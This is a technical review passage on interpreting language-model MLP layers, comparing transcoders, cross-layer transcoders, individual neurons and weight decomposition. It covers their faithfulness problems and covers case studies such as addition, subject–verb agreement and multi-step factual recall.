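*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders with transcoders on a model whose units are known. Its MLP layers combine a few of 8,192 fixed output vectors at a time. The transcoder scored better than the autoencoder on every measure in every configuration. An autoencoder trained on the layer's output only has to find some sparse way to represent that output, while a transcoder must also learn what in the input activates each unit. Ordinary MLP layers should be harder to recover, because the layers in this model have nearly the same form as a transcoder.

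### How one feature connects to another

Take feature i in one layer's transcoder and feature j in a later layer's, both at the same token. The activation of feature j is ReLU(e_j·x′ + c_j), where x′ is the input to the later layer. Leaving out layer normalisation, x′ is a sum of earlier outputs, so the earlier MLP layer contributes e_j·MLP(x). If the transcoder is accurate, we can substitute it for the layer:

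e_j·MLP(x) ≈ e_j·TC(x) = e_j·b + Σ_i z_i(x)·(d_i·e_j)

As long as feature j is active, its ReLU passes this sum on unchanged. The direct contribution of feature i to feature j is therefore

z_i(x)·(d_i·e_j)

Feature i's activation depends on the text, but d_i·e_j comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every text. If d_i·e_j is 0.5, feature i adds 2 to the input of feature j when feature i's activation is 4, and nothing when it is inactive. Attention heads are readable for a similar reason, since their attention patterns also vary with the text while W_OV stays fixed.

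The same method can trace a connection through an attention head. If the head at position t gives position s an attention weight of A_ts, position s contributes A_ts·(e_j·W_OV·x_s). Dunefsky and colleagues also multiplied e_j by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens directly activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

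"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" describes attempts to identify some features without reading any text that activated them, so that researchers wouldn't see only what they expected. For one feature in the ninth layer, the strongest contributions at the current token came from features for semicolons. Contributions from earlier positions came from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket. These inputs suggested that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and its top examples, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this. The method can work on a unit from an MLP layer, but a few case studies don't show how often it does.

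A large product d_i·e_j also doesn't mean that the model ever uses the connection. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, examined a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of its largest products linked it to apparently unrelated features. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two that are never active together can still have a large product. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each product by how active the two features are together:

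weighted connection = (d_i·e_j)·E[z_i·z_j] / E[z_j]

where E is an average over many texts. This made many more connections interpretable, but the results then depended heavily on the choice of texts, and some very small products received large weights. The weights show what a feature could do, but researchers still need data to find out what it does.

### Transcoders on the greater-than task

Dunefsky and colleagues also returned to the circuit that makes GPT-2 Small predict an end year later than the start year. Hanna and colleagues had shown that many neurons in MLP 10 produce this behaviour together, but not why each neuron activates as it does for a given year. A transcoder feature's encoder can help answer that question. The features in MLP 10 that varied most across start years received their input from earlier number features through head 9.1. They responded to start years in a certain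 range and raised the logits of the years that follow.

The next experiment compared features with neurons. It took the 100 features and the 100 neurons in MLP 10 that varied most across start years, kept only the top k, and set all the others to zero. Below 24 units, the features preserved the probability difference better than the same number of neurons, and a handful recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop because it raised all years about equally. The full transcoder did not fully match the original layer.

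The result supports the claim that features give a shorter description, but the comparison somewhat favours features. Training pushes most features to exactly zero, whereas GPT-2's neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so setting neurons to zero disturbs the model more. The features in this example also happened to have simple roles. In a blind rating of 50 features from each method in Pythia-410M, on general text, 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features were rated interpretable, a difference too small to show which method is better.

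*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) found a much larger difference between transcoder features and MLP neurons. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each unit responded to one kind of situation. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and MLP neurons averaged 2.05.

### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with only a few active features can apply only a low-rank linear map to a given input, while the MLP layer it imitates can apply one of much higher rank. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

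f(x) = W_2·TopK(W_1·x + b_1) + W_skip·x + b_2

TopK keeps only the K most active features. The next table compares these "skip transcoders" with autoencoders trained on the outputs of MLP layers, both with 32 active features. For detection, a language model read a description of a feature and judged whether it would be active in each of 100 passages, half of which did activate it. The loss columns give the increase in the original model's loss when the output of the transcoder or autoencoder replaces that of an MLP layer.

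| Model | Detection, autoencoder | Detection, skip transcoder | Added loss, autoencoder | Added loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia 160M, a transcoder without the extra matrix W_skip scored 78.7% on detection but raised the loss by 1.23%. Most of the gain in readability therefore comes from imitating the layer, while the gain in accuracy comes from W_skip. However, these scores don't require anyone to interpret W_skip. Since many MLP layers are close to linear, W_skip may compute much of the layer's output, and a list of active features doesn't describe that part.

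### Cross-layer transcoders

Similar features often appear in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen. To collapse such chains, they used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ·x^ℓ)

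ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{m≤ℓ} W_dec^{m→ℓ}·a^m

Here ŷ^ℓ is the reconstructed output of MLP layer ℓ, and JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When the largest version replaced every MLP layer in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test was hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and because an error in one layer affects all the layers after it. Even so, a replacement that changes half of these predictions is far from a full account of the model.

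Ameisen and colleagues also compared transcoders with neurons, keeping only the strongest neuron activations and setting the rest to zero. With the same number of active units, both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders did substantially better on reconstruction and interpretability. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) later found that neurons with a trained linear correction preserve the model's predictions better than transcoders do, although the neurons' reconstruction error is still higher.

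### Attribution graphs

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph. They first add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The replacement model's output then matches the original exactly, but only because the researchers have supplied whatever the transcoder missed. The graph's nodes are active features, input tokens, errors and output logits. Each connection from a feature has the strength

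a_s·w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of the source feature s and w_{s→t} adds up all the linear paths from s to the target t, including those through heads. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

One graph traces how the model recalls that Michael Jordan plays basketball, a fact the Google DeepMind team had also studied. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general, and "Michael Jordan" activates features about basketball. Suppressing either group greatly reduced the answer's logit but had much less effect on the other group, as the additive account of factual recall predicts. The graph shows less clearly how the model recognises the name. The "Michael Jordan" group includes a first-layer feature that already detects the full name, features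 for other celebrities, and a polysemantic feature that responds more strongly to "synergy". The researchers grouped these features because they have the same role on this prompt, so the hardest part of the lookup remains within a single group.

In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit, using features that respond to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The model needs these intermediate features for the same reason as in the study of athletes, since a unit that responds to both 1+4 and 2+3 must also respond to 1+3 or 2+4. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added two numbers ending in 9. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91, though by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

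In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Broader tests on the 18-layer model only partly support the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers perturbed both the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

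A graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends checking a cross-layer transcoder's accuracy on the particular model and task before relying on its circuits.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small. The transcoder had 589,824 features and predicted 59% of tokens correctly. The method found relevant features from a single prompt, with much less manual work than the original study. But the most influential feature made numbers above 60 more likely for almost any start year, and another responded only when the start year ended in 11. The features looked more like a collection of special cases than the neurons did. Goodfire notes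 that choosing features from many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

### Errors, split features and unstable dictionaries

Even the largest dictionaries leave part of each layer's output unexplained. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active. In an attribution graph, the unexplained part appears as error nodes with no incoming connections, so a path that reaches one stops there. On one prompt, 61% of the influence from input to output ran entirely through features with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with per-layer transcoders. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* argues that newer designs have made features more readable without explaining the errors, and that some of the error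 might be irreducible.

Dictionaries can also divide a concept among too many features, which researchers call feature splitting. In the chess study, one feature seemed to mark the square from which the model's preferred move starts. When the feature was active on a square, that square was the starting square 88% of the time, but the feature was active on only 1.7% of starting squares. Other features presumably cover the rest. Someone with a correct label for this feature would therefore still know very little about when the model represents a starting square.

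In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because a separate feature for "lion" already implies the first letter. The general feature then has exceptions that aren't in its label. Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders and sparse autoencoders have similar absorption problems, although the measurements were noisy. They expect other changes to training to reduce absorption, and note that these could be combined with transcoders.

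The dictionary also depends on the random weights from which training starts. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how many features in a transcoder had a close match in another training run:

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 31% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
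| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Most of the matching features correspond closely to single neurons. The others may still be interpretable, but retraining the transcoder will often produce different ones.

One reply is that two dictionaries can divide the same computation differently and both be correct, as two maps can divide a country into different regions. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) draws a related distinction between describing the right mechanism in an unnecessarily complicated way, which makes a model harder to understand, and describing the wrong mechanism, which defeats the purpose. The figures on training runs can't show which of these has happened, but they do show that a feature's description applies first to one trained dictionary, and that researchers need separate evidence to apply it to the model.

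### When a transcoder solves the problem differently

An autoencoder only has to represent a layer's activity in an understandable way, whereas a transcoder is meant to model how the layer works. That model can be wrong even if its outputs match the layer's. Olah calls agreement between the transcoder's mechanism and the layer's "mechanistic faithfulness", which is stricter than the usual measure of how much behaviour a circuit reproduces.

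Olah's demonstration uses a layer that computes absolute values with pairs of neurons, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns features that match these neurons almost exactly. But if one particular input, with its first three numbers equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, makes up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learns a separate feature for it, because the penalty on activity is lower for one active feature than for three. The original layer processes this input in the same way as any other, so the transcoder misdescribes the layer's computation even though it reproduces the output accurately.

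Olah's proposed remedy is to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input, by adding the penalty

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the toy model, this removed the memorisation feature. Real layers may need a looser match, because superposition would add slopes unrelated to the features present. Olah presents the work as preliminary and argues that ordinary transcoders can be only so wrong, since they have to reproduce the model's state after every layer with just one nonlinear step per layer.

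That limit is much weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because a feature in an early layer can supply the output of a later one directly. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network to test this. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer checks that both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second. It had learned a lookup table from the four inputs straight to the answer. In the actual network, ablating the second layer's neuron leaves nothing to compute the answer. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and they found both steps.

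The penalty on activity explains the shortcut. It depends on the length of all a feature's decoder vectors joined together, so once an early feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, that length is √4 = 2 times the length for one layer, while the lengths for four separate features, each writing to one layer, would add up to 4 times as much. Training therefore favours moving work into early features, whether or not the original model does the work there.

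Evidence from language models is consistent with this but less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had about the same number throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while with per-layer transcoders the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

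The two methods also gave conflicting accounts of how Gemma continues the text of the MIT software licence with "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence it changed the predictions from present-tense verbs to participles such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the licence.

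Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how Gemma does this, so the cross-layer account could be correct. One reader of their online post suggested that the toy transcoder's mistake matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test on inputs other than true and false. Another saw the licence example as a single missing feature. Lange and colleagues replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the model reaches an answer, and that the training penalty makes missing intermediate features likely in general.

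Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. They consider the shorter graphs worth the risk if researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them on the original model. Their method also works with per-layer transcoders or neurons.

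Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers. Another reader tried the first change on Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. Until a fix works, the most direct check is to ablate the connection between two layers in the original model. If the later layer depends on the intermediate result, the behaviour should break, as it did in the toy network, and a graph that omits that step is wrong.

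## Units taken from the model's own weights

A transcoder can describe a computation that the model never performs, because it is a separate network trained to imitate the original. Using the model's own neurons avoids this problem. Their outputs add up exactly to the layer's output, so the analysis has no reconstruction error and needs no extra training. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because they seemed too polysemantic and circuits made of them seemed far larger than circuits made of learned features. Work from 2026 suggests that much of this size difference came from the methods used to find the circuits.

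### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues represent an MLP layer's neurons by their activations before the final matrix, W_out (W_down in a gated layer), where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong numbers, because they treated each coordinate of the layer's output, after this matrix, as a unit. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, whose axes have no special status.

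The researchers tested both MLP activations and MLP outputs as units on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder prompts put other words between the subject and the verb. The researchers ranked units by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their averages. They calculated faithfulness from the logit difference between the two verb forms. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should eliminate the logit difference. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made of sparse autoencoder features.

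A better attribution method closed the remaining gap. Where integrated gradients averages many slopes, RelP (relevance patching) takes a single one, in a simplified copy of the model. The copy replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a constant, whose value comes from the input under study:

| Step | In the model | In the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by its own size | x divided by a constant |
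| SiLU | z·s(z), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) | z times a constant |
| Attention | Σ_j A_ij·v_j | The same sum with constant weights A_ij |

The score of neuron i is then

score_i = (a_i − a_i′)·(slope of the copy's output with respect to a_i)

where a_i′ is the neuron's activation on the other prompt of the pair. To see the difference, take a SiLU with input z = −1.28. Its output is about −0.28, but its curve is flat at that point, so a plain gradient gives the input no credit. In the copy the slope is s(z), or about 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives the full −0.28.

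RelP doesn't fix every problem that gradients have. In the earlier example of a neuron that needs only one of its two inputs, it still gives both a score of zero. This is one reason to check the resulting circuits on the original model, as Arora and colleagues did.

With RelP, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the preference for the right verb form. Neuron circuits in two Gemma 2 models were also close in size to autoencoder circuits. But the task is a choice between two verb forms, and setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever all the prompts have in common. The 200 neurons therefore distinguish singular from plural, and much of what the model needs to expect a verb may be elsewhere in the model.

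A circuit also includes connections. When Arora and colleagues traced these among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

They then tested the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An earlier Anthropic study had found both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with relevant automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in the earlier study. They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on five of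 the six groups changed the top answer as expected, but intervening on the "state" group didn't change it.

A single neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect. Its automated description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good causal evidence for the neuron's role. The evidence for the whole circuit is weaker, because the researchers chose neurons whose descriptions made sense and left the other 234 unexplained.

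### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If neurons are good units, a transcoder might learn to copy them. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, while a transcoder feature has only one, so they first needed a way to compare them. When g·x is large, σ(g·x) is close to g·x, and the neuron's activation is roughly

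(g·x)·(u·x) = ¼·[((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²]

The neuron is strongly positive when x points along g + u and strongly negative when x points along g − u. Each sign therefore has its own input direction and can count as a separate unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

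These are the shares for one family of transcoders, measured two-thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Neuron features in the dictionary | Their share of all feature activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The dictionaries all have 262,000 features, so larger models, which have more neurons, fill a larger share of each one. In transcoders for other models, neuron features accounted for 38 to 65% of activity, but they were rare in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activity rose from near zero at the start to over half by the middle of the model.

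The remaining features correspond much less closely to anything in the layer. Olah had suggested comparing Jacobians to test whether a transcoder computes its output the same way as the original layer. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only 0.05. The test somewhat favours neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. It also covers only very small changes to the input.

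When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained their 32,000-feature transcoder, about 94% of the neuron features reappeared, but only about 9% of the other features did. In some of their transcoders, the other features stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training, which would explain why they differed between runs. But in another type of transcoder, most of the active features moved away from their starting directions, so this explanation may not apply to all transcoders.

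The result also depends on where training starts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each encoder near a neuron's direction, the share of features at least loosely aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Ordinary training may therefore miss neurons that would have worked as well as the features it finds.

In 2025, Ye and colleagues compared neurons with learned features by keeping only the strongest neuron activations and treating each neuron as a feature. Neurons could match sparse autoencoders on standard benchmarks. But random neurons did almost as well as real ones in their description test, so the match may be partly because such benchmarks are easy.

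### Where learned features are still better

Besides having a lower reconstruction error, transcoders are much better than neurons at isolating specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the single unit that best detected each of 1,500 pairs, such as "social security". They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, however, the best neuron did at least as well as the best transcoder feature in every model they compared.

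The advantage on word pairs varied greatly with the transcoder's training. One transcoder for Qwen 3 4B matched the pair in 21.7% of cases, and another, trained in a more standard way, in 2.6%. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, reached 20.1% without a transcoder. This fits the superposition hypothesis, since word pairs are numerous and individually rare, and fewer of them have to share neurons in a model that has more.

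In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated a second, then decided which unit a new passage belonged to. It did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features when the passages came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when they covered the whole range of strengths. A neuron feature in Gemma 3 4B is typically active only about a third as often as the neuron it matches, so a transcoder that copies a neuron leaves out many of its activations.

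The weaker activations may still be meaningful. Shabalin and Piotrowski could sort them into several groups, each with a theme, as we would expect if a polysemantic neuron has a limited number of roles. They also found one case where learned features made these roles clearer. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, but none was specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons were specific to red, much as in the example with six features on four neurons. A single case doesn't show how often models do this.

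Neurons are therefore a reasonable first choice for a circuit in the later layers, and using a transcoder there requires evidence that it adds something. The case for neurons is much weaker in the early layers, where models recognise names and phrases.

### Neurons that do arithmetic

The most detailed descriptions of neurons so far come from studies of arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) proposes that language models calculate with a "bag of heuristics". Each of many neurons detects a simple pattern, such as a result within some range or with a certain remainder, and promotes the answers that fit. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of 90 to 99 and another raises those of all numbers ending in 5. Neither neuron computes the sum, but if both are active on "36 + 59", 95 is the only answer they both promote.

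That work used almost only symbolic prompts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* describes a retest of the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The researchers ranked MLP neurons in the later half of Llama-3-8B separately for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. They set the other MLP neurons in those layers to their averages and left the attention heads and earlier layers unchanged. When each list contained 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the shared neurons restored nearly all of the normal performance on addition and subtraction.

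The researchers also looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons fixed almost none. This shows that the shared neurons represent answers in much the same way across formats. It is less clear that the neurons compute the answers in the same way, because activations from a successful run may already contain the answer.

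The labels were less stable across formats than the neurons. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and about 20% for multiplication. Many of the differences were partial, because a neuron could have several labels and most of them usually matched. The circuit was also large, with about 800 shared neurons responding to digit patterns in the result for addition alone. "Bag of heuristics" therefore describes a general style of computation better than it describes any particular calculation.

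Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give a much more compact account of one step. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February, although it represents months in a circle and might be expected to move six places around it. When the researchers copied part of its internal state from such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model never named a month, and it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

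The addition takes place mainly in the MLP layer of block 18. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues trained a method to locate the few directions in the residual stream that carry the sum. They then selected the neurons whose output weights lay largely within those directions, which were 28 of the layer's 14,336. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 86%.

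Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period T write to the same plane in the residual stream, where the sum is represented as an angle:

θ_T = 2π·(a + b)/T

For 18 + 4, the plane with period 10 represents the sum as an angle of one-fifth of a turn, which would also fit 2, 12 or 32. The plane with period 2 shows only that the sum is even. Longer periods narrow the range, and together the planes identify 22. Within a plane, each neuron contributes a vector whose length depends on its activation, and these vectors add up to one at the correct angle.

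The gate helps to explain how the neurons get these activations. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 read one number through g and the other through u, then multiply the results. One neuron's gate is active for hours that are multiples of five, while its other weights respond to offsets such as six or eleven. Products like this are useful because

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

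so a layer can get the angle of a sum by adding products of functions of the two separate numbers. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both sets of weights.

This is the closest anyone has come to describing part of an MLP layer as precisely as researchers describe attention heads. The description covers what the neurons read, how they combine it, what they write and why the nonlinearity is necessary. It also leads to predictions. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones, and ablating only those two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

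The account is still incomplete. Most errors that remained with only the 28 neurons active involved two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed neurons with long periods. They didn't study how later layers turn 14 into February, and they analysed only one model. Addition may also be an unusually favourable case. It follows a rule that applies to every pair of numbers, so reusable intermediate steps are useful for a model to learn, whereas the model in Google DeepMind's study had to memorise the athletes largely one by one.

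### Searching for groups of neurons without choosing a task

In all these studies, researchers chose a task and then looked for its neurons. Shilov and colleagues reversed the order. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million passages and scored the neurons at the last token with

score = |a·(slope of log p with respect to a)|

where a is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. An algorithm for finding clusters in networks then divided these neurons into "communities" of up to 128.

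The researchers tested the communities on another ten million passages, using KL divergence to measure how much the next-token prediction changed. A community explained a set of layers on a passage if it met three conditions:

- Ablating the community changed the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Ablating nearly all MLP neurons in those layers also changed it by at least 0.7.
- Keeping the community and ablating nearly all the others changed it by no more than 0.2.

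The last two tests left a few neurons untouched because they are important on most passages.

One community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 passages ending in "an", ablating it changed the prediction by a median of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, ablation changed the top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers (these six and four of the neurons that are nearly always important) changed the prediction by 0.053.

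With the other neurons in these layers ablated, removing any one of the six had almost no further effect, but removing all six changed the prediction by 4.56. Ablating neurons one at a time does not reveal this kind of redundancy. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the change in the prediction from 0.05 to 7.37.

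In 10.3% of passages, a community explained at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of passages had twelve or more such layers. When a language model classified the communities, it put 42.3% in the category of common phrases, such as "each other", and only 3.7% in retrieval and computation. The automatic labels are rough, but most of the communities seem to perform simple functions that are needed often.

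Shilov and colleagues stress that 10.3% is not an upper limit. Their method uses only the last token, so it can't find neurons that work together across positions, and it may miss rare behaviours. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that small groups of neurons already explain most of what a model does.

### Describing the neurons in a small circuit

After finding a faithful circuit of 200 neurons, researchers still have to work out what each neuron does. Wang and colleagues assigned every head in the indirect-object circuit to a class, but fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the Dallas circuit belong to any group.

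Automated descriptions help less than we might expect, because they usually cover a neuron's strongest activations on general text. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute when a sum has a certain last digit. If we randomly pick one sum that ends in 1 and one that doesn't, a neuron in layer 21 contributes more to the first 99.9% of the time. According to its description, it responds to "and" before lists. Another neuron contributes when the tens digit is 6, but its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson. He was US president for much of the 1960s, but only someone who already knew the neuron's role in addition would notice the link to 6.

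These roles are unlikely to be accidents of searching through many neurons. Arora and colleagues ran the same search for remainders after division by other numbers, such as 3 and 7, and found almost nothing. The exceptions were 2 and 5, which divide 10. Descriptions of the neurons' top-activating examples leave out the roles they play when the model adds numbers.

Reading the examples more carefully can improve a description. In a 500-neuron agreement circuit, an automated label for one neuron referred vaguely to "objects or concepts". When the researchers read the neuron's examples, they found that it responds to plural subjects in English. But they knew what to look for because they already knew that the circuit was about agreement. Reading examples for every neuron would also be a lot of work, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons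 for a person to interpret easily.

Describing groups of neurons is more promising. The six neurons for "an" have a clear function as a group, and researchers can test it without labelling each neuron. Of the 20,339 passages on which the full community passed all the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". In the separate sample of 8,000 passages, the community also mattered on most other texts ending in "an". A description that passes both checks covers when the group acts and what it does, as a functional analysis should.

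For addition, the periods let researchers organise 28 neurons into a few groups with one formula. They found this structure partly because they already had an idea from mathematics of what to look for. The Dallas circuit has no comparable theory, so its groups are based on short descriptions and the effects of changing the activations. A small causal circuit makes functional analysis much easier, but researchers still have to work out why its neurons belong together.

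### Decomposing the weights

Neurons may also be the wrong way to divide the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead break each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. In the first matrix of an MLP layer, one piece can contribute to the inputs of many neurons, and one neuron can receive input from many pieces. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

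Countless sums of this kind would give the same matrix, so training has to choose a useful one. On any input, as few pieces as possible should be necessary. If we multiply each piece by a number m_c,

W(m) = Σ_c m_c·u_c·v_cᵀ

the model should keep its output when m_c is 1 for the necessary pieces and anything from 0 to 1 for the rest. During training, an adversarial procedure searches for the values that do the most damage. If two pieces are redundant, the search can find the damage from removing both, so the method has to count at least one of them as necessary.

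The pieces come from the model's own weights, so they can introduce a shortcut that the model lacks less easily than a transcoder can. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. With standard training, it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active units than transcoders did. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less feature splitting. The researchers also edited some of the pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

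In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, which supports the suspicion that heads, too, are only approximately the right units. In the MLP layers, the nonlinearity still acts on the sum of the pieces, so a clear description of each piece doesn't fully determine how they work together. The method also hasn't yet been shown to work on a model near the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

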